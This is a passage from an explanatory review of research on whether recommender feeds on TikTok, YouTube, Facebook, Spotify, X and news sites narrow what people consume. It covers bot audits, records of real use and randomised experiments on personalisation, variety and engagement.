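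Half of the 64 accounts in the main group started with two interests, cooking and one contentious topic (flat-earth theory, vaccination, climate change or US politics). About 70% of their feed soon matched their interests, but almost all of that was cooking. Another 25 videos on the contentious topic after three days barely changed the balance.

The other half, eight accounts per topic, started with the contentious topic alone and engaged with cooking only when TikTok showed it. Over 15 days, the accounts assigned to climate change saw a total of 6 videos about it, compared with 126 for vaccination, 735 for flat-earth theory and 5,117 for US politics. Cooking eventually dominated the feeds in the first three groups. In the politics group, it levelled off at about a quarter of the feed and never overtook politics.

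Pecher and colleagues call the shift to cooking a neutralising effect and regard it as a good sign, since the topics it displaced attract misinformation. A person who wants variety might disagree, because matching videos, mostly about cooking, eventually filled around 80% of these feeds. The script contributed to this because the accounts responded positively to every cooking video they were shown, but they did the same with every matching vaccine video. The researchers found that hashtags about vaccines and about US politics were similarly popular, so popularity doesn't fully explain why TikTok kept one topic and dropped the other.

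### Partisan skew during the 2024 election

Another four accounts in the same audit engaged with left-wing and right-wing videos equally for nine days in January 2026. Their feeds leaned heavily to the left, with the left-wing share rising from roughly 85% to 90% (about −0.7 to −0.8 on a scale from −1, all left, to 1, all right). The researchers warn that events in the US at the time may explain some of this.

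A much larger audit during the 2024 presidential campaign had found a skew in the other direction. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) analysed 323 runs with new accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia. In *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the team explains that each account ran on a factory-reset phone and watched up to 400 videos from channels aligned with one party, then spent six days watching whatever the For You feed offered. Connection losses and bot detection spoiled many of the 567 runs the team attempted.

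Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more from the opposing side, most of it attacks on Democrats. Likes, comments, shares and follower counts did not explain the imbalance in any of the 48 models the team built. However, the channels used to train the accounts were not perfectly matched, because the Republican ones more often belonged to independent creators and the Democratic ones to officeholders.

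A partisan skew is different from a loss of variety. Suppose ten of every hundred videos in Ana's feed are political, seven from her own party and three from the other. Ben's feed also has ten, nine from his party and one from the other. Ben's feed leans more toward his own party, so its political videos are less varied than Ana's, but the other ninety videos in each feed could cover twenty subjects. The skew that Ibrahim and colleagues found matters for elections, but it doesn't show that either group's feed narrowed.

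In another audit of the same election, TikTok hardly responded to an interest in news. Ge, Gautam and colleagues (2026) ran about 200 accounts for *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok*, and these saw 217,064 different videos. Even the accounts that engaged only with news and politics received an average of fewer than 0.30 news videos per session, plus 1.60 other political videos. A companion paper, *How candidates evoke identity and issues on TikTok* (Tomkins, Ge and Rothschild, 2025), describes what appear to be the same accounts. The accounts used TikTok in a browser for half an hour twice a day and differed in how many news and lifestyle channels they followed.

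By contrast, the politics accounts that Pecher and colleagues ran a year later each received about 43 political videos a day, in at most an hour or so of viewing. The two teams counted political videos differently, and TikTok may have changed in between. The accounts also signalled their interests differently. The later ones had searched for politics and skipped nearly everything except politics and cooking, while the earlier ones relied at least partly on following other accounts, which may have little effect when done in a browser.

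### Repeating an audit three years later

The doubt about browsers comes from an earlier Kempelen Institute project, *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025). Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues ran an audit in January and February 2025, then used European data protection law to request TikTok's records of their accounts. The viewing histories matched the bots' activity almost exactly, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that used only the website, while likes and follows made in the mobile app appeared as expected. If TikTok's recommender also lacks this information, browser audits that rely on likes or follows will underestimate how much a feed narrows. The gaming and food accounts also ran in a browser, but their rewatching and quick skipping would still have signalled their interests.

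Mosnar and colleagues mainly tried to reproduce two audits, by Boeker and Urman (2022) and by Vombatkere and colleagues (2024). They ran pairs of accounts that differed in one respect, such as how long they watched certain videos or whether they liked them. Each account watched 250 videos in each of four sessions. Mosnar and colleagues found that watch time affected the feed most, whereas the earlier researchers had found that following creators had the largest effect.

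They couldn't tell how much of this change was due to TikTok. Some of the original scripts had bots watch videos of interest for less time than the others, which could have hidden the effect of watch time. In the new audit, the missing likes and follows could have hidden the effect of those actions. The results also depended on the measure of similarity. On a strict measure of shared hashtags, the feeds of most accounts located in other countries were about a tenth as similar to American accounts' feeds as the American feeds were to one another. On a looser measure, they were around 65% similar to the American feeds, which were 80–90% similar to one another.

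Even accounts that behave identically can get very different feeds. In the test designed to measure this variation, the average hashtag similarity between two identical accounts was 10%, compared with 35% in the 2022 audit. Chance could therefore explain much of any result based on one or two accounts, such as the results for each persona on Bilibili.

### How much of the narrowing comes from the script?

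An account that watches one topic and skips everything else gives the recommender a far clearer signal than most people do. If this exaggerates narrowing, audits with a weaker contrast between wanted and unwanted videos should find less of it. Three of the TikTok audits allow a rough comparison:

| Audit | Matching videos | Other videos | Matching share of feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | rewatched, liked, creator followed | watched for 5–10% of their length | 52–67% |
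| Pecher and colleagues | watched in full, liked, bookmarked | skipped after 1–2 seconds | about 70–80% |
| Mosnar and colleagues | watched for up to four times their length, or liked | watched for 25–100% of their length | about 36% |

The figures fit the prediction, but the studies also differed in their topics, dates and ways of classifying videos. The reproduction study provides better evidence because its researchers varied watch time for the same set of interests. Watching matching videos twice made little difference compared with watching them once, while watching them four times clearly increased their share. Extreme behaviour therefore does produce a more extreme feed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the number of categories on Bilibili also fell for agents that imitated ordinary viewing.

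Short runs create the opposite problem, because they can miss changes that appear late. In the flat-earth feeds, cooking took the lead only after five days, and in the vaccination feeds it passed half of all videos only towards the end of the 15 days. An audit that stopped after two or three days would have missed both changes. In the politics feeds, the share of matching videos dropped to about 20% near the end of the third and sixth days before recovering, which the researchers interpret as exploration. An audit that ended on either of those days would also have been misleading, because the feed would have appeared to be widening.

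Fast narrowing is also harder to interpret because the test accounts are new. Some of the early fall in variety may be the accurate learning that Feng and colleagues described, and it is weak evidence about somebody who has used the app for five years. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their bots capture only the earliest stage of a user's time on the platform. Longer runs are hard because platforms look for bots and ban them. Mosnar and colleagues lost five accounts towards the end of their audit and found another fifteen banned afterwards.

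Researchers have responded mainly by making test accounts behave more like people. Older audits often matched videos against a fixed list of hashtags. Pecher and colleagues used a language model that could also use what people said in the videos. In their tests, adding transcripts improved how well the model identified topics by 2% and political or other stances by 6%. Zhao and colleagues trained their agents on recorded behaviour, and researchers studying YouTube have had bots replay real people's viewing histories. Mosnar and colleagues also call for audits that run for longer, cover several platforms and publish their code, so that others can tell a change in the algorithm from a change in the method.

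The agents' realism is still limited. Persona B's agent, whose feed lost 40% of its categories, misjudged watch time by an average of 19 seconds per video, no better than a language model without the training. Its tastes also stayed fixed until the researchers reversed them. A real person might get bored after a few hundred similar videos and start skipping them, which could slow or stop the narrowing.

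## Do real people's feeds narrow, and how much is their own doing?

Records of real use show less dramatic narrowing than audits with scripted accounts. In some records, what people consume becomes less varied over time, while in others it stays about as varied. On Facebook and YouTube, users' own choices seem to explain much of the political lean in what they read and watch. It is much harder to tell what shaped the preferences behind those choices, because people form some of them while using a personalised feed.

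### Films, news and songs

The earliest of these studies, *Exploring the filter bubble* (2014), followed people who rated films on MovieLens. Nguyen (2014), who presented the work, explains the method in a blog post. The team discarded each person's first 15 ratings, which MovieLens collects to learn a newcomer's tastes. They also discarded ratings from the next three months, when people may still be rating films they saw before they joined. They split the remaining ratings into blocks of ten and used descriptive tags to measure how similar the films in each block were.

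Nguyen and colleagues compared MovieLens users who took recommendations in at least half of their blocks with users who never took any. The films that MovieLens recommended became slightly less varied over time, and so did the films that people rated. But people who took recommendations narrowed less than people who ignored them. The researchers suggest that narrowing happens naturally as someone's preferences develop. Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar reproduced this pattern with simulated users in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*. In their model, recommendations kept each person's consumption more varied but made different people's consumption more alike.

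Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015), in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, tried to separate the effects of friends, ranking and clicking. All three worked for Facebook. They used the records of 10.1 million American users who had stated a political ideology in their profiles, and classified 226,000 news stories by the politics of the people who shared them. They then measured how much "cross-cutting" news, meaning news from the other side, got through at each stage:

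| | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-cutting share of news from random users | about 45% | about 40% |
| Cross-cutting share of news from friends | 24% | 35% |
| Reduction due to Facebook's ranking | 8% | 5% |
| Reduction due to the user's clicks | 6% | 17% |

The last two rows compare cross-cutting stories with stories from the user's own side. A conservative was 5% less likely to be shown a cross-cutting story and, once it appeared, 17% less likely to click on it. Facebook (2015) described the feed as "slightly more aligned" with the user's ideology. Bakshy and colleagues conclude that individual choice limits exposure more than the algorithm does, which fits their figures for conservatives but not for liberals. A summary that *Science* published with the article gives 15% for ranking and 70% for clicking, both higher than the article's own results.

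The study treats six months as a single period, so it can't show whether anyone's feed narrowed. A follow-up post, *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015), adds that only 25% of active adult users in the US stated an ideology. These users logged in more often than others and were more likely to be men.

For music, the largest study is by Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020). *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* covers more than 100 million subscribers, who played songs about 70 billion times in 28 days. The researchers separated songs that people found for themselves, for example by searching, from songs that came through personalised playlists, curated playlists and automatic radio stations. They placed every song in a mathematical space where songs that often share a playlist lie close together, and then calculated:

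score = average similarity between each song played and the centre of all the listener's songs

A lower score means more variety. Unlike entropy, the score reflects how different the songs are, so a person who alternates between funk and Gregorian chant scores lower than one who alternates between two Beatles songs.

The music people chose themselves was typically much more varied than the music Spotify chose for them. Listeners also tended to use recommendations less as their tastes broadened. Part of the gap in variety may reflect what people use recommendation features for, since a radio station built from one song is supposed to sound like that song.

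### Why comparing heavy and light users misleads

Recommendations appear to add variety in the MovieLens study and to reduce it in the Spotify study. Neither study can establish cause, because people decide for themselves how much to rely on recommendations.

Suppose Ana listens to eight genres a week and searches for most of her music, while Ben listens to two and lets the app choose. Even if recommendations had no effect on either of them, comparing the two would show that the heavier user of recommendations hears six fewer genres. If Ana were the one who liked to ask for suggestions, the same comparison would make recommendations look like the reason for her variety.

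Anderson and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing each person's self-chosen listening with the same person's recommended listening. This controls for lasting differences between people, but not for differences between occasions. Ana might choose her own songs when friends visit and put on a recommended dance playlist when she runs. Changes over time are also ambiguous. If she hears jazz at a concert and starts searching for it, her variety and her share of self-chosen music both rise, even if recommendations had never narrowed her listening.

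Studying people as they join a service gives a somewhat better comparison. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) reports that adopting Spotify expanded the range of music people listened to. A wider range makes any two listeners more likely to overlap by chance. After adjusting for this, the researchers found that adopters' listening became less alike, especially among heavy users. But Spotify also gives people instant access to millions of songs, so its recommendations may not be why their listening diverged.

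### Narrow days and broad months on TikTok

The records that TikTok users donate to researchers are incomplete. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) explains that TikTok provides only the last 180 days of viewing history, and lists each video's link and start time but not how long the person watched. Researchers have to infer watch time from when the next video started. If someone's feed narrowed in their first month and has been stable for the three years since, these records will show only the stable period.

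In *Counting How the Seconds Count*, Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026) collected histories from 100 people, mostly aged 18 to 34. They used a model that processes images and sound to sort 2.65 million videos into 100 clusters. To check the clusters, they showed 22 people two pairs of videos at a time, one pair from the same cluster and one from different clusters. The participants picked the matching pair 85% of the time.

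On an average day, a person's feed included videos from about 52 of the 100 clusters. About half of their watch time went to just five clusters, and about 80% went to twenty. These proportions stayed almost constant over the 160 days analysed, so daily viewing was concentrated but did not become more so. About four of the top five clusters changed from one day to the next. Over the whole period, the median user spent only 21% of their watch time on their top five clusters and 52% on their top twenty.

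The researchers call the daily pattern a "micro-bubble" and describe the longer-term pattern as diverse. Some of this contrast comes from how the shares are calculated. If Ana watches only cooking on Monday and only travel on Tuesday, her top topic takes up 100% of each day but only 50% of the two days together. Choosing a new top five each day will always give at least as high a share as using one top five for the whole period. Chance probably also contributes to the daily changes in the top five, because one long video can push a cluster into it.

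The clusters also don't always match subjects. One contains people talking into microphones, and another people talking to the camera while they cook. The videos of someone who watched only football commentary could be spread across several clusters, while podcast clips on many subjects could fall into one. The study is good evidence against steady narrowing in the style and general content of what people watched over about five months, but weaker evidence on whether they narrowed to one subject that appears in many formats.

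Masood and colleagues also tested the belief that liking a video immediately brings more of the same. Across about 83,000 likes, the next 10, 50 or 100 videos were slightly less similar to the liked video than the ones before it. This doesn't prove that likes have no effect. People may like a video at the end of a run of similar ones that would probably have ended anyway. TikTok's website also loads videos in batches of about 5 to 11, so it may have picked the next few before the user liked the video.

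### How many people are affected?

An average can hide a small group whose feeds are very narrow. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing had enough data to look for such a group, but they can't determine its size from their main measure.

Sukiennik, Gao and Li (2024), in *Uncovering the Deep Filter Bubble*, followed 400,000 people for a year from the day they joined a Chinese short-video platform. Each video was labelled with one of 58 broad categories (such as sport), one of 326 middle ones (such as football) and one of 512 fine ones (such as a particular team). The researchers left out videos that people skipped immediately, then calculated each person's weekly coverage, the share of all categories they had seen that week.

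Coverage of the broad categories fell towards the end of the year, while coverage of the middle categories did not fall and coverage of the fine ones changed little. The researchers give the example of a new user who at first watches games, films and music. By the end of the year, the person watches mostly games, but in more genres. A drop in viewing probably doesn't explain the fall in broad coverage, because it would likely have reduced coverage at all three levels.

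Coverage fell most clearly over time at the broadest level of classification. This complicates the earlier point, which Feng and colleagues took from the same study, that filter bubbles look stronger under more detailed classification. Coverage was lower at the finer levels at any given time, partly because nobody can watch enough videos in a week to sample hundreds of categories.

To estimate how many people were in a bubble, Sukiennik and colleagues counted everyone who saw fewer categories than the median user that week. They found that the overall proportion stayed roughly constant, but it would do so even if everyone's feed narrowed, because the median would fall too. Suppose five people see 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 categories. The median is 8, and two people, or 40%, fall below it. If everyone's variety then halves, they see 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the median drops to 4, and two people are still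 below it. The proportion can shift a little when many people tie at the median.

Most people's coverage of the 58 broad categories centred on about 0.2, or roughly 12 categories. A small cluster of users had coverage close to zero, which could mean that their feeds were extremely narrow or that they hardly used the app.

A later study from the same group linked low variety to addictive use. In *Can't Stop Scrolling*, Wang, Sukiennik and colleagues (2025) gave 239 people a six-question test on topics such as restlessness when they couldn't use the app and failed attempts to cut down. The test classified 137 of them as addicted. The researchers trained a model on these people's platform records and used it to label 10,111 users, most of whom had never taken the test. The model labelled 6,190 of those users as addicted in the most recent month.

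Over ten months, coverage fell in both groups. The users labelled as addicted watched more videos but had lower coverage of the broad and middle categories. The two groups had similar coverage at the finest level. But when the researchers counted people below the median, the non-addicted users were more likely to be in a bubble at the broadest level, which the researchers acknowledge conflicts with the coverage result.

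The labels are also uncertain. In tests, the model's accuracy averaged 67%, although the best version reached 81%. The model predicted addiction partly from the number of fine categories a person had watched, so comparing the variety of viewing in the two predicted groups is partly circular. Even if the link is real, its cause is unclear. A narrow feed might encourage compulsive use, compulsive use might give the system more data for narrowing the feed, or something else, such as boredom or loneliness, might lead to both.

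### Bots that copy real people

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, compared people's choices with what the recommender would have offered the same people. They used the browsing records of 87,988 Americans to extract sequences of 120 YouTube videos that individuals had watched. They selected 125 of these sequences, 32 from people who watched mostly centrist news and 93 from people who watched far-right content.

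For each history, four automated accounts watched the person's first 60 videos in order, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. They watched each video for half as long as the person had, up to ten minutes. The first account, the control, then watched the next 60 videos that the person had actually watched. The second always chose the top suggestion in the sidebar, the list that appears beside a video. The third picked at random from the top 30 sidebar suggestions, and the fourth picked at random from the top 15 videos on the homepage.

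The researchers gave each video a partisan score based on its channel and calculated:

preference = score of what the person watched − score of what the recommender chose

Suppose the control account's videos average 0.15 on the right-wing side and those of the account that follows the top suggestion average 0.06. The researchers attribute the difference of 0.09 to the person. A negative difference would mean that the recommender led to more partisan videos than the person chose.

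The accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan content, on average, than the people they had copied. The difference was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right content in the person's history. Each additional far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by about 0.002 to 0.003, so 20 such videos would widen it by half to three-quarters of the standard deviation of 0.08, other things being equal. Results were similar for people who watched mostly far-left content.

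In a second experiment, they tested how quickly YouTube adjusts when a user's viewing changes. Accounts first watched 30 videos from the history of a person who watched a lot of far-right content, then switched to videos from a centrist's history. After about 30 centrist videos, the sidebar looked like a centrist's, and far-right recommendations had almost disappeared. The homepage also became neutral on average after about 30 videos, but it still showed a small proportion of far-right videos when the test ended after 90. When accounts started with 120 videos from the far-right viewer's history instead of 30, the homepage took longer to adjust, but the sidebar adjusted just as fast.

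Histories dominated by far-right content made up only 1.12% of the sample the researchers drew from. A random selection of 125 would have included only one or two, so the researchers deliberately chose many more. An average over all YouTube users would show almost nothing about this group.

The experiment measured partisanship, not variety, so an account shown only football highlights would score as moderate. It took place in early 2023, used desktop histories and compressed months of viewing into two or three days. YouTube had changed its recommender in 2019 to reduce borderline content and misinformation, so the results don't show whether complaints from before that change were justified.

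The bots followed suggestions mechanically, whereas real users choose among them. If a list of 30 suggestions contains one extreme video, a bot picking at random will usually miss it, but a person who wants it will click. The suggestions would be moderate on average and would still have helped that person find the video. To measure how much the suggestions helped, researchers would need to know what the same person would have watched without them.

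### Whose preferences are they?

Several findings support holding users responsible. MovieLens users' choices narrowed even when they ignored recommendations, conservatives on Facebook filtered out more opposing news than the ranking did, and YouTube viewers chose more partisan videos than the recommender would have. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also point to earlier studies of browsing records. In those studies, people on average did not watch more radical YouTube videos over time, and the radical videos they watched closely matched what they looked at elsewhere on the web. If YouTube alone were creating these interests, we would expect people's viewing to become more radical the longer they used it.

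The main objection is that people's preferences may come partly from what their feeds have already shown them. Sukiennik and colleagues note that short-video users form and reveal their interests in the same place. They cite the mere-exposure effect, the psychological finding that people tend to like something more after encountering it repeatedly, but add that too much sameness can bore people. In the Facebook study, the ranking algorithm took account of which websites a person had clicked on before, so users' choices and the algorithm were not fully separate there either.

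Suppose Ana liked cooking and travel equally, but her feed favoured cooking for a year and she grew fonder of it. She now chooses cooking 80% of the time, while the recommender on its own would show her 65%. Researchers using bots that copied her would attribute the extra 15 percentage points to her preference and find that the recommender had a moderating effect. They would be right about this month, but without the past year's feed she might still be choosing cooking only 50% of the time. The experiment can't detect that because every bot starts with the history that the feed helped to create.

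This objection is probably weaker for political views, which people also get from family, friends and other media, than for a taste for a particular kind of short video. Platforms also differ in the evidence they collect. YouTube users can search for a video or open a channel they subscribe to, which gives the system evidence of interests it didn't suggest. TikTok's feed plays one recommended video after another, so most of its evidence is reactions to videos the system selected. The finding that YouTube moderates its most partisan viewers may therefore not apply to TikTok.

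Past viewing is also an imperfect guide to what people enjoy. Masood and colleagues had regular TikTok users browse their own feeds for ten minutes and rate the content. Sessions that differed more from a person's history got slightly higher ratings, but they should have got lower ones if people's histories simply recorded what they wanted. To find out how much a feed shapes what people want, researchers would have to give similar people different feeds for long enough that their tastes could diverge.

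## What do randomised experiments show about personalisation, variety and opinions?

Researchers have randomly assigned people to different feeds, though only for periods ranging from a single viewing session to about six months. Personalisation reduced the variety of what individuals consumed in some experiments but not in others. One news site got more clicks after it made its recommendations more varied. Effects on political opinions were mostly small or too small to detect.

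### Podcasts on Spotify

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of recommending podcasts to 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in April and May 2019, the app's home screen showed each of them a row of ten podcasts. For one group, a neural network picked the podcasts based on each person's music history and demographic details. The other group saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country. Both groups received some personalisation, so the experiment can't show what would happen without recommendations.

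Close personalisation increased the number of podcasts streamed per user by 28.9%. To measure variety, the researchers calculated the entropy of each person's listening over 13 categories, such as comedy and true crime. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower in the closely personalised group.

The researchers warn that this 11.5% is not a causal effect, because the personalised row persuaded extra people to try podcasts. Suppose Ana listens to two categories whichever row she sees, while Ben tries a single podcast only if he sees the personalised row. Listeners then average two categories in the comparison group and 1.5 in the personalised group, even though Ana's listening has not narrowed.

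To get around this, Holtz and colleagues estimated the effect on people who would have streamed a podcast with either row. The entropy of their listening fell by 0.070, which is about 0.03 on the normalised scale from 0 to 1. So personalisation seems to have slightly narrowed what these people heard. The estimate depends on guessing who they were from their age, gender and length of time on Spotify.

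The category labels add some uncertainty. Podcast creators can choose several labels for one show, and the researchers divided each stream evenly among the show's labels. Someone who plays only one show therefore has an entropy of 0 if it has one label and 1.39 if it has four. The people drawn in by the personalised row streamed only about 1.5 podcasts each, so the number of labels per show could matter a lot. Holtz and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the difference came from people choosing shows with fewer labels.

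They also measured how much listeners differed from one another:

difference between listeners = average of (1 − cosine similarity)²

The cosine similarity compares one person's mix of categories with the average listener's, and equals 1 when the proportions are identical. It rose from 0.710 to 0.753 with close personalisation, an increase of about 6%. Listening also spread more evenly across podcasts. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when every podcast gets the same number of streams, fell from 0.69 to 0.64. Personalisation therefore narrowed individual listening a little while making people less alike, the pattern Pariser feared.

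The personalised row also affected listening in parts of the app where both groups had the same options. Streams that began outside the home screen rose by 10.5%, and their entropy was 3.3% lower among people who had any such streams. But the differences between the groups shrank quickly after the two weeks, and some disappeared. Spotify briefly removed the row and later gave everyone the personalised version, so the follow-up can't show what longer exposure would have done. The results do suggest that two weeks of personalised suggestions did not permanently change what people wanted to hear.

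### Why a shop found the opposite

In *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (2017, final version 2019), Lee and Hosanagar analysed an experiment on a large retailer's Canadian website. Over two weeks in August 2013, the site had 1.14 million visitors. Most saw no recommendations. About a tenth saw a panel of other items that viewers of the same product had viewed, and about another tenth saw other items that its buyers had bought.

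Both panels concentrated sales on fewer types of product. The best-selling subcategory made up 5.6% of purchases when shoppers saw what other buyers had bought, compared with 2.2% when they saw no recommendations. The top five subcategories made up 14.5%, compared with 10.0%. Less popular products also sold more, but they lost market share because popular products gained even more.

Yet the researchers found no consistent fall in the variety of what each person bought. Individual variety rose among film buyers. Shoppers who saw the "also bought" panel combined more genres, but many chose comedies. Comedy's share of their film purchases was 11 percentage points larger than the share of action, the leading genre among shoppers without recommendations. The evidence about individuals is limited because most buyers bought only one item during the two weeks.

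Fleder and Hosanagar had shown that this combination was possible, using a theoretical model in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2009). Holtz and colleagues illustrate it with four people who each consume a different item, A, B, C or D. If recommendations lead all four to consume both A and B, each person's variety doubles, but they all consume the same items and nobody consumes C or D.

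Holtz and colleagues attribute the conflict between the two experiments to differences in the algorithms, the settings and the measures of variety. The comparison groups probably matter as well, because whether personalisation makes people more alike depends partly on what they would see without it. Spotify's comparison group saw a list of the most popular podcasts, which already steers people towards the same ones, so personalising the list made their choices less alike. The retailer's comparison group had no recommendations, so adding a panel built from other people's purchases made shoppers' choices more alike.

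A third experiment, by Claussen and colleagues, took place on a news website. According to Holtz and colleagues, personalisation reduced the variety of what each reader chose, including in parts of the site that were not personalised.

### Replacing the feed with a chronological one

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) removed the ranking algorithm altogether in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, a study run in cooperation with Meta during the 2020 US election. For three months, some consenting Facebook and Instagram users saw the newest posts first, while others kept the usual ranking.

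People with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the platforms than people with the usual feed. That follows from the figures in the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, where participants with the usual feed spent 73% more time per day than the average American user and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more.

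On both platforms, the chronological feed also contained more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources than the algorithmic feed. On Facebook, it contained less uncivil language and more posts from politically moderate friends and from sources with ideologically mixed audiences. These measures don't show whether people's feeds covered more subjects.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, ran a similar experiment without the platform's help. In the summer of 2023 they paid American X users to stay on either the algorithmic "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed for about seven weeks. The main sample was 4,965 people. Some of them also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see in each feed, which gives an unusually direct comparison of sources:

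| Type of account | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| News outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Official accounts | 4.8% | 5.1% |
| Other | 4.5% | 4.7% |

The largest change was in the share of posts from news outlets, which the algorithm cut by more than half. Across the five types, normalised entropy was 0.83 for the chronological feed and 0.77 for the algorithmic one, a modest difference. These figures pool everyone's posts, so any one person's feed could have become more or less varied. The algorithmic feed also shows posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, which adds a kind of variety that the five types don't capture.

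The mix of topics changed less than the mix of sources. Political posts made up 46.5% of the chronological feed and 50.2% of the algorithmic one. The share of conservative posts was 14.6% in the chronological feed and 17.1% in the algorithmic one, while the share of liberal posts was 32.0% and 33.0%. The algorithm also strongly favoured popular posts, with an average of 13,212 likes per post compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed.

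Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those whom the researchers moved to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists. When the researchers checked what each group would see in a chronological feed at the end of the experiment, posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common for people who had been moved than for people who had not. Switching personalisation off may therefore not undo all of its effects, because a chronological feed still shows the accounts people followed while personalisation was on.

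A modelling study, *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), suggests that a chronological feed could lead people to engage less but spread their attention more evenly over the accounts they already follow. The model let users see only accounts they had retweeted before, so it leaves out anything new an algorithm might have helped them discover.

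### The option that European law requires

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's interests or behaviour. Companies don't have to make the version without profiling the default, and Article 38 sets no standard for how varied the feed must be.

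The effect on variety will depend on what replaces the profile. If a platform shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order, a person who follows only cooking accounts will see only cooking. The platform could instead show what is generally popular, which might introduce that person to several new subjects but would also give many people nearly the same feed. Spotify's bestseller row resembles the second option, although it used age and gender and so probably counts as profiling.

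The Meta and X experiments involved American users, so they provide only indirect evidence of what the European option does. They also provide little evidence of how many people would choose it. Before the X experiment began, 24% of participants were using the chronological feed. They were active users of a platform that offered it as a tab beside the algorithmic feed, and they were older and more likely to have a college education than the people on the default. Fewer people may use an option they have to look for in a settings menu.

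### Does variety always cost engagement?

A platform that earns money from attention has little reason to offer variety if it makes people leave. The editors of NU.nl, a free Dutch news site, worried instead that personalisation would keep readers from seeing the full range of the news. In *Enhancing Diversity in News Recommendations Increases Click-Through Rates*, Verachtert, Falk and Bauer (2026) randomly divided the site's users into four equal groups and tested three remedies for two weeks in January 2025.

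All four groups had the same basic recommender, which recommends new articles similar to those a person has already read. The simplest remedy took the best-scoring article from each of the site's six broad topics in turn. The other two started with twice as many high-scoring articles as the list had places for, then repeatedly removed the one most similar to all the others until the right number remained. One measured similarity with BERT, a language model that represents the meaning of a text as a series of numbers, and the other with TF-IDF, an older method that compares texts by their distinctive words.

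| Method | Intra-list similarity | Most common number of topics in the top five | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.17 | 2 | 11.61% |
| Topics in turn | 0.16 | 5 | 10.74% |
| Removing similar articles, BERT | 0.11 | 3 | 11.91% |
| Removing similar articles, TF-IDF | 0.13 | 2 | 11.62% |

The BERT method produced the most varied lists, as measured by text similarity, and got the most clicks. The method that took topics in turn covered the most topics and got the fewest clicks. With only six topics, it often had to include articles from a topic the reader didn't care about, and one of the six consisted of games and interactive features. It also did little to reduce repetition, since the same celebrity can appear under general news, sport and culture.

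A varied list can attract more clicks because a recommender that scores each article separately may fill the whole list with articles on the same interest. Suppose Ben wants football news on 50% of his visits and economic news on another 30%. A list of five football articles has something for him on half of his visits, but replacing two of them with articles about the economy raises that to 80%. If the two replacements were about opera, which he never reads, the change would only remove football articles he might have clicked.

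The gain at NU.nl was 0.3 percentage points, and two weeks of clicks can't show whether readers became more loyal to the site. Readers may not have noticed the added variety. In March 2025, Verachtert and colleagues showed everyone the BERT lists for one week and the original lists the next, and asked visitors to one page to rate them. The BERT lists scored higher for relevance (3.69 out of 5, against 3.38). They scored slightly lower for variety (3.48 against 3.67), but that difference was not statistically significant. Only about 1.5% of the people asked responded, and the two weeks could have differed in other ways, so the ratings are weaker evidence than the clicks.

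Holtz and colleagues interpret their Spotify results as a trade-off between engagement and diversity, but their estimates suggest that the gain in engagement and the loss of diversity occurred largely in different people. The extra listening came from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast. Those who would have streamed one anyway had less varied listening and streamed slightly fewer podcasts. The earlier Spotify study by Anderson and colleagues also found that people with more varied listening were less likely to leave the service and more likely to start paying for it. That is only a correlation, but it gives a company some reason to consider more than immediate engagement.

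*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested feed changes for much longer. It used a browser extension to alter what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. One of its five rankings added news from 95 credible sources with a range of political leanings. Another replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. Two favoured constructive posts, and one of these also pushed down hostile ones. The fifth recommended posts that contradicted political stereotypes.

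Averaged over all five rankings, active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Participants also reported slightly fewer positive experiences. Most of these rankings were not designed to widen the range of subjects, so the results don't isolate the effect of variety itself. But they show that a platform's ranking can change for months with very little effect on how long people stay, at least on desktop computers.

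Variety therefore doesn't always reduce engagement. The effect seems to depend on whether the new material matches another of the user's interests. This fits the sleep-reminder experiment, where content that the ranking had held back led people to watch more.

### Slanted feeds and political opinions

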